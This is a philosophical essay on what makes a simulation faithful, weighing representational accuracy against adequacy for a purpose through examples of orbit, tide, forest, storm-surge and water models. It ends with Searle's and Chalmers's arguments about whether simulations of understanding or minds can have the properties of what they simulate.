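# What Counts as a Faithful Simulation: Purpose, Behaviour in Use and the Limits of Fit

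## Models, simulations and the dispute over faithfulness

A simulation stands in for something that is hard to study directly, and people run it to learn how the real thing behaves or would behave. Computer simulations entered science through meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and researchers now use them in fields as far apart as astrophysics and epidemiology. No simulation reproduces its object in every respect, so someone has to decide which differences matter, and two people with different questions can reach opposite judgements about the same simulation.

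A program that computes the motions of the Sun, the Earth and the Moon can treat each of them as a point, with a mass and a position but no size. Such a program is excellent for an astronomer who wants to know where the Earth will be in its orbit next spring. A ball made of even shells of matter pulls on things outside it exactly as if all its mass were at the centre, and the Earth is close enough to such a ball that the error is barely noticeable. But the program is useless to a harbour engineer who wants to know how high the tide will rise. Tides occur because the Moon pulls about 7 percent harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, and a program that treats the Earth as a single point cannot represent that difference, however fast the computer.

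Neither the astronomer nor the engineer has made a mistake, which leaves open whether the program is a faithful simulation of the Earth. Some philosophers and modellers hold that there is a fact about how closely it resembles the Earth, and that the astronomer and the engineer differ only in how much resemblance they need. Others hold that there is no such fact until someone has asked a question.

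### Target, equations, program, run

The *target* is the system, real or imagined, that a model is about. A *model* represents the target, and can be a set of equations, a program or a physical replica. A *simulation* runs a model through time to learn how the target behaves. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich (2010), in *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation*, illustrate the difference with a study of how smallpox would spread through Portland, Oregon. The underlying model is a static table of about 181,000 locations and the times at which each inhabitant enters and leaves them. The simulation begins when the researchers infect a few of the simulated inhabitants and run the model forward in time. A simulation does not need a computer. A scale model of San Francisco Bay, covering about an acre and a half, uses pumps to imitate the tides and rivers.

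The Stanford Encyclopedia defines computer simulation both narrowly and broadly. Narrowly, a simulation is a program that works out the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. Broadly, it is the whole study, including the choice of model, the programming and the reasons for believing the conclusion. The choice of definition matters for faithfulness because a simulation in the narrow sense can solve its equations well even if they are the wrong equations.

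Some definitions of simulation require faithfulness. In 2004 the philosopher Paul Humphreys required that the model in a simulation "correctly represents" its object, so an unfaithful simulation would not count as a simulation. Ramon Alvarado's 2023 definition requires only that someone designed the representation to mimic another system, or supposed that it does. Alvarado's definition seems better for judging simulations because it includes unfaithful ones.

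Getting from the Earth to a computed prediction about it takes three steps, and each introduces its own kind of error. In the first step, from target to equations, a modeller decides to include gravity, ignore the solar wind and treat the Earth as a point. Errors at this step are errors about the world, such as a missing force or a wrong mass.

Turning the equations into a program introduces a different kind of error. The equations describe a planet whose velocity changes at every instant, but a computer can only calculate its motion in steps. The crudest method moves the Earth in a straight line for a day at its present velocity, then corrects the velocity and moves it again. In one day the real Earth falls about 22,000 kilometres towards the Sun from that straight line, so after a single step the simulated Earth is 22,000 kilometres too far out. With steps of an hour, the error at the end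 of the day drops to about 900 kilometres. Serious orbit programs use much better methods. The error arises because the program only approximates the equations, not because anyone has misunderstood the solar system. The program may also contain ordinary bugs, such as a plus sign where the programmer wanted a minus.

The last step is to run the program. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest, and the details can depend on the compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, changing the language, the compiler or the machine often changes the results. A run also needs starting positions, which come from telescopes and contain measurement errors.

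### Verification, validation, calibration and idealisation

*Verification* is the check that a program correctly solves its equations. One can run the orbit program with one planet and one sun and compare its output with the exact orbit, which is a known ellipse. Where no exact solution exists, the usual test is to shrink the steps and see whether the output converges.

*Validation* means checking whether a model is good enough for an intended use, usually by comparing it with the target. An astronomer might start the program from last year's positions and check whether it places Mars where telescopes observed it. Because validation depends on the intended use, the same program can pass the astronomer's validation and fail the engineer's.

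*Calibration* means adjusting a model's free parameters until its output fits observations. If a planet's mass is uncertain, a modeller can try different values until the computed path of its moon matches the observed one.

Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines *idealisation* as "the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories". A standard classroom example is the stone that falls without air resistance. *Models and Simulations in Material Science* (2013) describes modellers leaving out quantities that they know have some influence, because the model would otherwise be too complex to use. This is a common reason to idealise, but modellers may also leave a process out to see what difference it makes.

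Naomi Oreskes and colleagues objected in 1994 that the terms "verification" and "validation" imply more certainty than testing a model can give. The philosopher Eric Winsberg makes a different objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, which is that the two checks cannot be cleanly separated. Modellers sometimes choose their equations partly to cancel the errors that solving them in steps will introduce. It then makes little sense to show first that the equations are right and then that the program solves them, because the success comes from the equations and the program together.

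### Two views of what makes a simulation good

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, contrasts two views of what makes a model good. On the first, *representational accuracy*, a model is better the more accurately and completely it represents its target, and the ideal is a perfect and complete representation. This standard does not depend on the model's purpose, so a model that treats the Earth as a point ranks below one that gives it a shape and oceans, whatever either is used for. Parker defends the second view, that a model is adequate or inadequate only for a purpose.

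Practitioners had noticed the same split long before. Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, described a choice between "two fundamentally different views of the world", one from classical statistics and the other from decision theory. Classical statistics supplied what he called absolute measures, which do not depend on the context in which a model is used. Modellers correlate the simulated values with the historical ones, push the correlation as high as possible, and treat any model below a threshold as invalid.

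The accuracy view looks strongest when people use a model to answer a new question. If a model represents its target accurately, its results should fit good observations of the target whenever and wherever someone compares them. Parker grants this, and a model that merely served one purpose offers no such assurance. Makers often cannot foresee the new questions. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that adequacy for a purpose can stop being a good way to evaluate models of data when some people generate the data and others use them. Much the same difficulty seems to arise when makers hand a simulation on to strangers.

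Parker also considers an argument, credited to an anonymous referee, that the practical reasons for using crude models will disappear as computers get faster. On this view, all that will eventually matter is how a model represents its target, and a high-fidelity model will serve a broad range of purposes. The point-like Earth would then be only a stopgap. Parker replies that some reasons for preferring simpler models, such as the limits of human understanding, may well persist, and that scientists have to evaluate models today.

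The accuracy view also finds some support in how modellers check idealisations. The textbook method is to de-idealise a model by putting back what the modeller left out and seeing whether the result still holds. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers' standard account of this procedure is too idealised. They would relax how close a model must come to something more realistic, but they still take de-idealising to mean moving the model in that direction.

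The main argument on the other side is that comparing a simulation with its target means nothing until someone specifies the relevant respects and degrees. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich draw this conclusion from Nelson Goodman's 1972 point that any two things resemble each other in infinitely many ways. Statistics does not remove the difficulty. *Models and Simulations in Material Science* notes that different measures of distance can rank the same models differently. A single overall score also requires somebody to assign weights to the criteria. Even *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025), written by engineers who want to quantify fidelity, has as its first axiom that such evaluation is "necessarily subjective and conceptual". It warns against relying on numerical accuracy alone and also considers whether the key phenomena are present. For example, a model that treats the Earth as a point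 can give its positions very accurately but omits the tides altogether.

Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* describes two forest models that make a harder test. Beech forest once covered much of central Europe. It was mostly thick canopy, with patches of other species and ages where the beech was thin, and ecologists wanted to know what caused the patches. Christian Wissel's 1992 model is a grid whose cells pass in order through four states: open ground, pioneer trees such as birch, mixed forest and mature beech. It also has a rule that when an old beech falls, its neighbour to the north is suddenly exposed to strong sun and may die. This rule makes the grid turn patchy from a random start. A later model called BEFORE, published in 2004, adds four layers of height to every cell, gives the tallest trees crowns that shade the ground, and includes storms. It also produces patches, and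 it shows that storms synchronise neighbouring parts of the forest, which the first model could not show.

Ecologists judged BEFORE to be a better model than the Wissel model, but Weisberg thinks it is misleading to call it more accurate. Both models are far from the truth, and the Wissel model is not meant to represent the height of the forest, so it does not get the height wrong.

A defender of the accuracy view can reject this by replying that completeness counts as well as accuracy, and that a model without height is further from a complete copy. I think most readers would agree that this reply works for this pair only because BEFORE includes so much more than the other model.

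A third model might include height and storms but leave out the deadly sunlight. It is hard to see how anyone could say whether this model is closer to the forest than Wissel's, or further away, without some view of what the model is for.

Climate scientists have judged models separately for different purposes, which a single ranking from best to worst would not have allowed. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) recounts how they doubted some models in CMIP6, the sixth round of an international comparison project. They gave those models less weight or none when estimating future warming, but kept them for some other variables.

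The accuracy view has a weaker version that is easier to defend. If one simulation matches the target at least as well as another in every respect, and better in one, then it is closer, and nobody has to assign weights. This ranking is partial, because many pairs of simulations can't be compared this way. The two sides still disagree about cases where the closer copy serves its user worse. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) argues that complexity in a model can obscure the biology, and that the criteria of success must depend on whether the model is meant to describe, explain or predict. Defenders of the accuracy view will answer that an unintelligible copy is unhelpful but still perfectly faithful. Those who judge a simulation by its purpose will then ask what the word "faithful" adds once we know what the copy can and cannot do for us.

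In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss argue that computer simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems". They point out that scientists have always studied one thing to learn about another, such as mice to find out whether smoking causes cancer in humans, or a small wing in a wind tunnel to learn about a large one in flight. In their view, whether the model suits the target is an old question about modelling, and whether the computer has solved the equations is a question for mathematicians. Winsberg replies that the combination of features is new, even if each of them is familiar.

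If Frigg and Reiss are right, the problem of faithfulness is at least as old as the scale model, and what people have learned from using mice and wind tunnels as models applies to computer simulations too. On Winsberg's view, anyone judging a computer simulation must also examine how the equations and the method of solving them work together.

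## Stating the purpose and the context of use

An astronomer and a harbour engineer who disagree about a simulation of the Earth can often settle the disagreement by saying what each wants to use it for. "Predicting the tides" is too vague a purpose, because a dock builder wants to know the highest water level of the next fifty years, while a ship's pilot wants to know the depth over a sandbar at four o'clock this afternoon. A simulation that serves the pilot well may be useless to the builder.

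Wendy Parker's *Model Evaluation* gives a detailed account of how to judge a model by its purpose. For Parker, a purpose is a goal, usually to find something out or explain it, even when the reason for doing so is practical, such as protecting a town from floods. Some goals also restrict how one may reach them. A forecaster may want a prediction that is right because the model includes the main causes, rather than by luck. Many goals need to be clarified before anyone can test a model against them. Whether a model explains how a drug inhibits activity in the brain, for example, depends on what counts as an explanation.

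### Working once and working reliably

In a very weak sense, a model is adequate if somebody, using it in some way, could sometimes reach the goal. Parker sets this sense aside and defines two stronger kinds of adequacy.

The first kind of adequacy concerns a single use. A model is adequate for a purpose on a particular occasion if and only if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate on that occasion, even if she would often go wrong using it in a similar way to explain other changes in the climate.

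The second kind concerns a type of use, which Parker also calls a context of use. A model is adequate for a purpose in a context if and only if people who use it in that context are very likely to achieve the purpose. Parker's example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near. The purpose is to predict whether the water at certain places on the coast will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. The context consists of forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, the procedure they follow, and ordinary circumstances, in which the computers have power and the climate resembles today's.

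Forecasters might succeed once by luck, but if they almost always succeed, the model probably has some property that helps them, such as a good enough representation of the processes that control the surge. A model can be adequate in a context even if nobody ever uses it there, because adequacy concerns what would happen if someone did. Parker gives no figure for "very likely", because the figure should depend on how much is at stake.

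Neither kind of adequacy comes in degrees. Parker therefore adds *fitness*, for goals that people can achieve to a greater or lesser extent, such as improving Illinois high school students' knowledge of geography. One ranks the possible achievements, from the smallest improvement that would count as a success to the largest that anyone wants. The higher the achievement a model is adequate for, the fitter it is. Suppose one teaching model almost always raises test scores by at least 10 points, and another almost always raises them by at least 5. The first is fitter. A third model that raises scores by 30 points half the time, and otherwise not at all, has the best average but is not even adequate, because a teacher can't count on it for any improvement.

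### Users, methods and surroundings

On Parker's account, a model has to suit the target, user, method, circumstances and goal together. It can represent its target well and still fail. A physical model for teaching may be so sensitive that vibrations in the room stop it working. A set of equations may be very accurate but too complex for its users to find the explanation they want.

In Parker's example of a failure due to method, a prediction program contains an idealisation that happens to amplify the errors its users commonly make when they estimate the starting conditions. Its predictions are therefore poor, but a team that estimates the starting conditions differently might use the same program successfully. The best representation of a target can depend on who will use it and how, so modellers cannot choose the representation first and consider the users separately.

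Very different models can also suit the same purpose. To find out whether a new drug relieves symptoms better than an old one, one scientist might use mice and another might simulate the drug's molecular chemistry, and both might get the right answer. The traits that make the mice adequate have almost nothing in common with those that make the simulation adequate.

Engineers record part of the context in an experimental frame, which specifies the inputs, the outputs and the conditions under which they observe a system or its model.

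### An accurate model that fails and an inaccurate one that works

A less accurate model can be more adequate for a given purpose, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a town floods when a storm surge exceeds 3.0 metres, and that forecasters order an evacuation whenever their model predicts a surge above that height. Model A always predicts a surge 0.2 metres too low. Model B is always wrong by 0.6 metres, but it overestimates surges above 3.0 metres and underestimates the rest.

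| Actual surge | Evacuation needed? | Model A: prediction and order | Model B: prediction and order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m | No | 1.6 m, stay | 1.2 m, stay |
| 2.4 m | No | 2.2 m, stay | 1.8 m, stay |
| 2.7 m | No | 2.5 m, stay | 2.1 m, stay |
| 3.1 m | Yes | 2.9 m, stay (wrong) | 3.7 m, evacuate |
| 3.6 m | Yes | 3.4 m, evacuate | 4.2 m, evacuate |

Model B's average error is three times as large as Model A's, yet it leads to the right order every time. Model A misses the surge of 3.1 metres, and it would miss any other surge above 3.0 metres and up to 3.2. Suppose that 2 in every 100 surges fall in that band, and that the town requires the right order at least 99 times in 100. Model A then leads to the right order only 98 times in 100, so it is inadequate. Model B is adequate and therefore ranks first by adequacy, despite its larger average error.

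This ranking holds only for the evacuation. An engineer designing a sea wall, who needs the height of each surge to within 0.3 metres, should choose Model A. The ranking also depends on how forecasters use the model. If they notice that Model A is always 0.2 metres too low, they can add 0.2 metres to each prediction, much as weather forecasters correct known biases in their models' output. Model A would then be adequate for the evacuation too, without any change to the program.

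Weil proposed borrowing from decision theory, in which the value of information to a decision maker is how much it improves the decision. Suppose that each missed flood costs the town 50 million dollars more than an evacuation would. Over 100 surges, the town would save 100 million dollars by using Model B instead of Model A as it stands. Reducing B's error from 0.6 metres to 0.1 would save nothing, because the town would issue the same evacuation orders. Weil argued that investment in better information reaches diminishing returns at a point that differs from one decision to another. Any fixed standard of accuracy will therefore be too strict for some decisions and too lax for others.

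Weil's evidence came from two models that he and his fellow consultants built for the life insurance division of a large financial company. The division used the first, in 1975, to decide how fast one group of products should grow. The second, in 1980, covered six groups of products and helped managers work out a marketing strategy. Both models reproduced the division's past about equally well, mostly to within 5 or 10 percent. But Weil considered the first better for forecasting, because it calculated many influences on sales that the second took as inputs. The second was better for comparing the financial results of different strategies.

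Weil also required that managers have enough confidence in a model to base important decisions on it. People can be confident in a bad model, but Weil further required that the decisions it supports turn out to be correct. He counted both projects as successes, although he was judging his own consulting work. His strongest evidence is that, by late 1975, the first model had forecast sales and profits much more accurately than conventional methods had.

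### A water model for the Rhine delta

*Fit for purpose?* (Haasnoot, van Deursen and colleagues, 2014) describes a model that its authors built and judged in much the way Parker recommends. The Dutch government wanted to protect the Rhine delta from floods and keep it supplied with fresh water as the climate changes. The model's purpose was to screen and rank possible sequences of policy actions up to the end of the century. This required a great many runs, under many different futures, within a five-year programme.

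The team therefore chose a fast, simplified physical model. *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment* (Lusk and Elliott, 2022) reports that the team accepted inaccuracy that was too small to matter to the decision. They turned "accurate enough" into a list of closed questions. One was whether the model, run for past years, put the water levels of certain important lakes on the correct side of the thresholds for serious damage. Model B would do well on such a question, but Model A might not.

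Nobody could test the model directly on its purpose, because at most one of the simulated futures will happen. The team instead checked whether the model responded plausibly to changes. For example, they altered the dikes in the model and looked at whether flood damage fell by an amount that experts and local stakeholders found believable. They concluded that the model was fit for screening and ranking policies, and that a more complex model could supply the details later.

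Parker points out that the team never explain why a "yes" to all of their questions is enough to make the model adequate. Also, if the experts share a mistaken belief about the delta, a model built on that belief will pass the plausibility checks.

The Netherlands also has a much more detailed model, the National Water Model, with problems that the simplified one avoided. It couples several older models and computes groundwater levels on a grid of 250-metre squares. Policymakers cannot use results that arrive after the decision, however accurate they are, and Mens, Minnema and colleagues (2021), in *Dilemmas in developing models for long-term drought risk management*, report that stakeholders increasingly found the National Water Model "too slow and too complex".

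Mens and colleagues explain that building the National Water Model from existing models made stakeholders more willing to accept its results, an advantage that a purely technical comparison would miss. A quick tool developed alongside the model leaves out groundwater and seawater intrusion, so it cannot assess policies that depend on either.

### When nobody can tell whether a model is adequate

The philosopher Joel Katzav objected in 2014 that evaluators often cannot find out whether a model is adequate for the purposes they care about. He argued from climate modelling, where scientists would like to know whether their models can predict the climate of distant decades to within a stated margin of error, but have no good way of checking. Katzav proposed asking instead whether the results are "real possibilities", meaning roughly that we have no good reason to think they could not happen.

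Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and that evaluators can judge with more confidence whether climate models are adequate for it. People who cannot tell whether a model is adequate for a demanding purpose can look for a less demanding purpose that still interests them. Sometimes they will remain uncertain whether the model is adequate for any purpose that matters to them. Parker regards this as an unfortunate limit on their knowledge, not a fault in the view.

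Parker is surely right about the last point. Doctors who cannot yet tell whether a drug works do not conclude that they should stop judging drugs by whether they work. The claim that Katzav has merely named another purpose is less impressive, because one can redescribe any standard as a purpose, even that of a perfect copy. It shows that Parker's view can accommodate Katzav's proposal, but not that it gives evaluators any help they would otherwise lack.

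The easier purpose may also be difficult. Climate models contain assumptions known to be false, and what follows from a false assumption need not even be possible. Corey Dethier's *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* argues that possibilities may be preferable in some cases but cannot replace probabilities as a general way of interpreting these models. Katzav's (2025) *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* rejects Dethier's argument, but concedes that a poor account of what "possible" means could undermine the case for using possibilities.

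Kadowaki (2022), in *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation*, uses simulations of galaxy formation to raise a more general problem. Galaxies change too slowly for us to watch one form. The simulations combine the gravity of dark matter, the flow of gas, and processes such as exploding stars, which programmers have to add separately because they happen on too small a scale for the simulation to resolve. Researchers can compare such a simulation with observations under only a few conditions. When they infer that it is adequate under other conditions, they assume that those conditions resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter.

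That assumption can be wrong. Before Einstein, physicists did not realise that speeds near the speed of light were a separate case, so they took the success of Newton's laws at low speeds as evidence that the laws also held at high speeds. Someone who writes down a context of use may make a similar mistake by grouping conditions in which the simulation works with conditions in which it does not.

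Kadowaki answers that a community of researchers should build many simulations whose contexts overlap. If two simulations of the same conditions disagree, at least one is inadequate, and the disagreement may help researchers find where they have drawn a boundary in the wrong place. In 2007 Oscar Agertz and colleagues compared particle-based and grid-based methods of simulating gas. Their comparison led others to investigate how each method handles the instabilities that mix fluids, and eventually led to better programs.

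The philosopher Marie Gueguen doubts that comparisons between programs can do this, because the programs tend to be either too different to compare or so similar that they share errors. Kadowaki accepts this for large comparisons with generic starting conditions but thinks that narrower ones, designed to test a particular suspicion, have worked. The Agertz case supports that reply. Kadowaki also admits that researchers may not come across the disagreement they need.

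Kadowaki says that claiming a simulation is accurate in all conditions requires even more assumptions about the untested ones, so the problem does not favour the accuracy view.

### Accuracy as a goal

Some critics think Parker's view suits applied science but is too narrow for science in general, because scientists sometimes only want to represent something accurately. Parker replies that accurate representation can itself be the purpose. An evaluator may also first measure how accurate a model is in various respects, and later work out which purposes it could serve.

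This reply succeeds when the scientists can say which features they want to represent and how closely, because an evaluator can then test the model against that goal like any other. If their goal is to represent everything as accurately as possible, an evaluator would judge every model the same way under both views, and Parker has only renamed the accuracy view.

Jacquart (2016), in *Similarity, Adequacy, and Purpose*, takes the middle position that evaluators should separately judge how similar a model is to its target and how adequate it is as a tool for answering questions. Both judgements depend on a purpose. But Jacquart holds that the justification for extending a model to something new, or for drawing conclusions about the world from it, comes from its similarity to the target.

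Suppose the forecasters lend the two surge models to a neighbouring town, which floods at 2.0 metres. For the five surges in the table, Model A now leads to the right order every time. Model B predicts 1.8 metres for the surge of 2.4 metres, and the town floods without warning. Model B worked in the first town because of where its errors happened to fall, so its record there was no reason to trust it in the second. Makers cannot guard against this if they do not know their users' purposes. Wallis describes a similar difficulty for models of data.

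Another complaint is that evaluators who judge by purpose will blame good models for their users' mistakes. If forecasters feed careless measurements into a good model of the atmosphere, they will get poor forecasts, and it seems unfair to call the model inadequate. Parker answers that the judgment applies only to that context, and that the same model may be adequate for other users. Scientists often need to know whether they will succeed with the methods they have, even if these are imperfect. The judgment also does not mean that they should repair the model, since better measurements might solve the problem.

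This is probably Parker's most successful reply. Model A, for example, becomes adequate once the forecasters change their method by adding 0.2 metres. The drawback is that nobody can certify a model as adequate for a purpose without also naming the users, the method and the circumstances.

### The ideal of a universal model

American Scientist's *Approximating Reality* (2023) argues against treating emulation, a perfect replica of a system at all scales and at all times, as the goal of modelling. An astrophysicist who studies how stars evolve over billions of years can reasonably treat a star as a sphere, but the same assumption becomes questionable in a study of how sound waves travel through the star. An emulation is the extreme case of a universal model, which could answer every question about its target. People who expect accuracy to be all that matters in the long run often have such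 a model in mind.

The article also argues that even a perfect emulation would produce only correlations, so scientists would still need simplified models to find causes. That seems too strong. With a perfect emulation of the Earth, one could remove the Moon, run the program again and see the tides shrink, which would be good evidence that the Moon helps to cause them. But the emulation would not supply a short explanation of how the Moon does this, and anyone looking for one would have to ignore most of the detail.

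Parker's appeal to the limits of human understanding answers the long-run argument well when the purpose is explanation. It is weaker for prediction, because people can use the output of a fast and perfect model without understanding how the model works. American Scientist speculates that artificial intelligence might one day overcome some limits of the human imagination, which would weaken Parker's answer for explanation too. Parker also replies that scientists have to evaluate models today. That reply sensibly limits the view but does not answer the claim about the long run.

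### Whether speed, cost and safety belong in the judgement

If a water model can be inadequate because it comes too late, evaluators consider more than whether its results are true. Philosophers distinguish *epistemic values*, such as accuracy, from *non-epistemic values*, such as speed, cost or public health. Lusk and Elliott define epistemic values as indicators of truth. According to the value-free ideal, only these values should count when scientists assess a hypothesis. Lusk and Elliott argue that anyone who rejects this ideal must hold that assessment has some goal besides truth, and that Parker's framework offers a way to state that goal.

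One of their examples, from a 1953 paper by the philosopher Richard Rudner, is a manufacturer who tests a sample of belt buckles and has to decide whether to accept that the whole lot is free of defects. Rudner argued that how sure one needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that this way of accepting hypotheses would allow a scientist to accept and reject the same hypothesis at the same time, if the buckles might end up either on trousers or on car seat belts.

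Lusk and Elliott remove the oddity by splitting the hypothesis in two. The first is that the test result is adequate for making buckles that hold up trousers, and the second is that it is adequate for making buckles that hold a person in a crash. A scientist can accept the first and reject the second without seeming inconsistent.

Lusk and Elliott apply the same idea to a faster method of assessing toxic chemicals that California tried. It made slightly more mistakes than the standard method, in both directions, but was vastly quicker. The standard method was so slow that many toxic chemicals stayed on the market while awaiting assessment. In 2014, Elliott and Daniel McKaughan argued that in such cases non-epistemic values can take priority over epistemic ones. Lusk and Elliott now think that talk of priority is misleading. Effective regulation requires a method that is accurate enough, quick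 enough and predictable enough for manufacturers. A very accurate method that treated every chemical as a special case would be inadequate because it would be slow and unpredictable.

This works well for deciding whether one method is adequate. When two methods pass, a regulator still has to choose between them, and Lusk and Elliott accept that ranking them by fitness means weighing one combination of speed and accuracy against another. Someone also has to decide what counts as accurate enough. The framework therefore moves much of the disagreement about values to an earlier stage, when people choose the purpose and set the requirements.

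The move is still useful because it separates two questions that people easily confuse. Whether Model A leads to the right order 98 times in 100 is a matter of fact, but whether that is good enough depends on how the town weighs flooded houses against needless evacuations. Lusk and Elliott suggest that defenders of the value-free ideal might accept this arrangement, since scientists would then assess only whether a model meets a stated purpose. They expect some critics of the ideal to resist, because scientists never have complete evidence that a model is adequate, and deciding how much evidence is enough may again depend on how bad it would be to be wrong.

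## Deciding whether information is enough or the real effect is needed

Some purposes require only information about a target, while others require the target's physical effects. An astronomer who wants to know where Mars will be next spring can find out from a computed orbit. A demolition contractor needs both information and a physical effect. She can learn where the debris will land from a simulation of the blast, but she needs real explosives to bring the building down.

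Turkle, in *Simulation and its Discontents*, mentions nuclear explosions simulated in immersive three-dimensional displays. A viewer can stand inside one and then go to lunch. For someone who only wants to study the blast, that safety is a large part of the attraction.

A more accurate representation does not help when the purpose requires the real effect. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a weather simulation and a storm are different physical processes, so no increase in resolution can turn one into the other. For watering a garden in a drought, even a leaky bucket is more useful than the best atmospheric model. Someone who judges models only by representational accuracy can rate the atmospheric model highly without considering whether it will help the gardener.

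Some simulations produce physical effects. The scale model of San Francisco Bay contains real water, which can make things wet. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, contrasts a synthetic heart, which pumps blood, with a computed heart, which pumps nothing even if the program mirrors a real heart exactly. Nothing in a computed solar system moves around anything else, either. The computer has physical effects of its own, but they aren't the ones needed. A computer simulating a furnace warms the room a little, but it would warm the room about as much if it were simulating an iceberg.

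### Searle's fire and rainstorm

The philosopher John Searle made the point famous in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), where he attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. If a customer in a story finds his hamburger burned to a crisp and storms out without paying, people can work out that he did not eat it, and Schank's program could draw similar conclusions.

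Searle remarked that nobody expects a simulated five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulated rainstorm to drench anyone. He asked why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand, and called the mistake a confusion of simulation with duplication. He pressed the point again in the *New York Review of Books* in 1982. One can set out the argument like this:

1. A simulation does not automatically have the properties of its target. Simulated fires burn nothing, and simulated rain wets nobody.
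2. Understanding is like burning and wetness, in that running a program that simulates it is not enough to produce it.
3. Therefore a computer that simulates understanding does not understand anything merely because it runs the program.

Simulated fires don't burn anything and simulated rain doesn't make anything wet, as Searle's main opponents accept. By itself, this premise supports only the conclusion that simulated understanding *need not* be understanding. To conclude that it never is, Searle also needs the premise that understanding is like wetness in that simulating it doesn't produce it, which his opponents deny. A long list of things that simulations fail to produce might be some evidence for that second premise if there were no cases where simulations succeed.

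Searle's case also rests on a thought experiment from earlier in the paper. He imagined himself alone in a room, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols, until his written answers were as good as a native speaker's. He would still understand no Chinese. The fire and the rainstorm come near the end, where he considers why so many people had believed that the right program is enough for a mind.

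The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports no consensus on whether the argument is sound. It also describes an objection from Jack Copeland, who agrees with Searle that one cannot infer that a simulation has a property just because its target has it. But Copeland thinks Searle makes the reverse mistake when he concludes that a network of neurons would not understand Chinese because the man in the room, who simulates the network, does not. Knowing that one thing simulates another is not enough to infer the properties of either from those of the other.

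### Calculators and old computer games

Some simulations do what their targets do. Reichert (2026), in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI consciousness*, gives the example of a program that simulates the hardware of a pocket calculator. If a shopper enters 7 + 5 on the simulated keys, the simulated display shows 12. This is a real answer, and she can use it just as she would use one from a physical calculator.

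Searle could answer with his view that calculators don't really calculate. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed, holding that people do the adding and merely use the machine. But this does not distinguish the simulated calculator from the plastic one. In Hauser and Rapaport (2005), *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, Larry Hauser imagines a laptop that emulates his calculator by following the same procedures. He finds it odd to say that one calculates and the other does not. Even if neither does, the laptop has duplicated everything the calculator did for the shopper.

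Emulators of the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, do the same for a more complicated machine. They are programs that let a modern computer run the old machine's software. Someone who plays an old game on an emulator is really playing it and can lose.

Whether the emulator is a simulation or the real thing depends on which of the old machine's properties one has in mind. Even if it only represents the machine, it reproduces the experience of playing on it, which is what the player wanted. An engineer who wants to know how the original chips worked may find the same emulator a rough approximation, and a collector who wants an original Commodore 64 will have no use for it.

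### Which properties carry over

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, gives a rule for telling which properties a simulation can replicate. The rule is based on a system's *causal topology*, the pattern in which its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. A property is an *organisational invariant* if every change that preserves this pattern also preserves the property.

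Most properties fail this condition. If you move an aeroplane to the ground without changing how its parts interact, it is no longer flying. If you gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, it would eventually stop extracting energy from food. If you replace the toothpaste in a tube with peanut butter, it is no longer a tube of toothpaste.

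Chalmers concludes that a suitably designed simulation replicates its target's organisational invariants and merely simulates its other properties. A hurricane has to involve wind and air, so a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane. Adding seems much more likely to be an organisational invariant, since people have built adding machines from gears, valves and silicon.

The rule requires the simulation to share the target's internal organisation, so matching the target's output may not be enough. A table with 10,000 entries could give the sum of any two whole numbers from 0 to 99 without carrying a digit. The table would be enough for a shopper adding two small bills, but not for a teacher who wanted to show a class how a calculator carries. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) likewise accepts that a film of a brain is not conscious, and that a device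 that copies only a mind's outward behaviour may lack the internal mechanism that matters.

### Why the rainstorm cannot settle the question about minds

Chalmers thinks that minds, like calculators, depend on how their parts are organised rather than what they are made of. He imagines replacing a small part of someone's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job, and adding a switch between the two. If experience depended on the material, flipping the switch might change what the person sees from red to blue. Yet the person could not notice the change, because the pattern of causes in their head would stay the same, and so would everything they did and said. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that experience depends on organisation.

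Harnad replies that the person fails to report a change only because Chalmers has stipulated that the circuit must produce the same behaviour. If feeling is a physical property like heat, it could disappear without anyone else being able to tell. Harnad thinks people mistake a simulation for the real thing with minds, and never with planets, because anyone can observe that a computed planet is not moving, but only the thinker can observe thinking.

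Harnad's reply shows that Chalmers's argument is not conclusive, but not that feeling is like heat. An ordinary computer running a simulation of a brain also may not share the brain's causal topology, since its parts do not interact the way neurons do.

People still cite the simulated rainstorm as though it settled whether a simulation could have experience. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) asks whether a perfect simulation of a storm, one that predicts every lightning strike and every inch of rain, is wet. It adds that a perfect simulation of a kidney does not urinate. Both points are correct and will seem decisive to readers who already think experience is a physical product like urine, but readers who think it is more like a calculation have no reason to change their minds.

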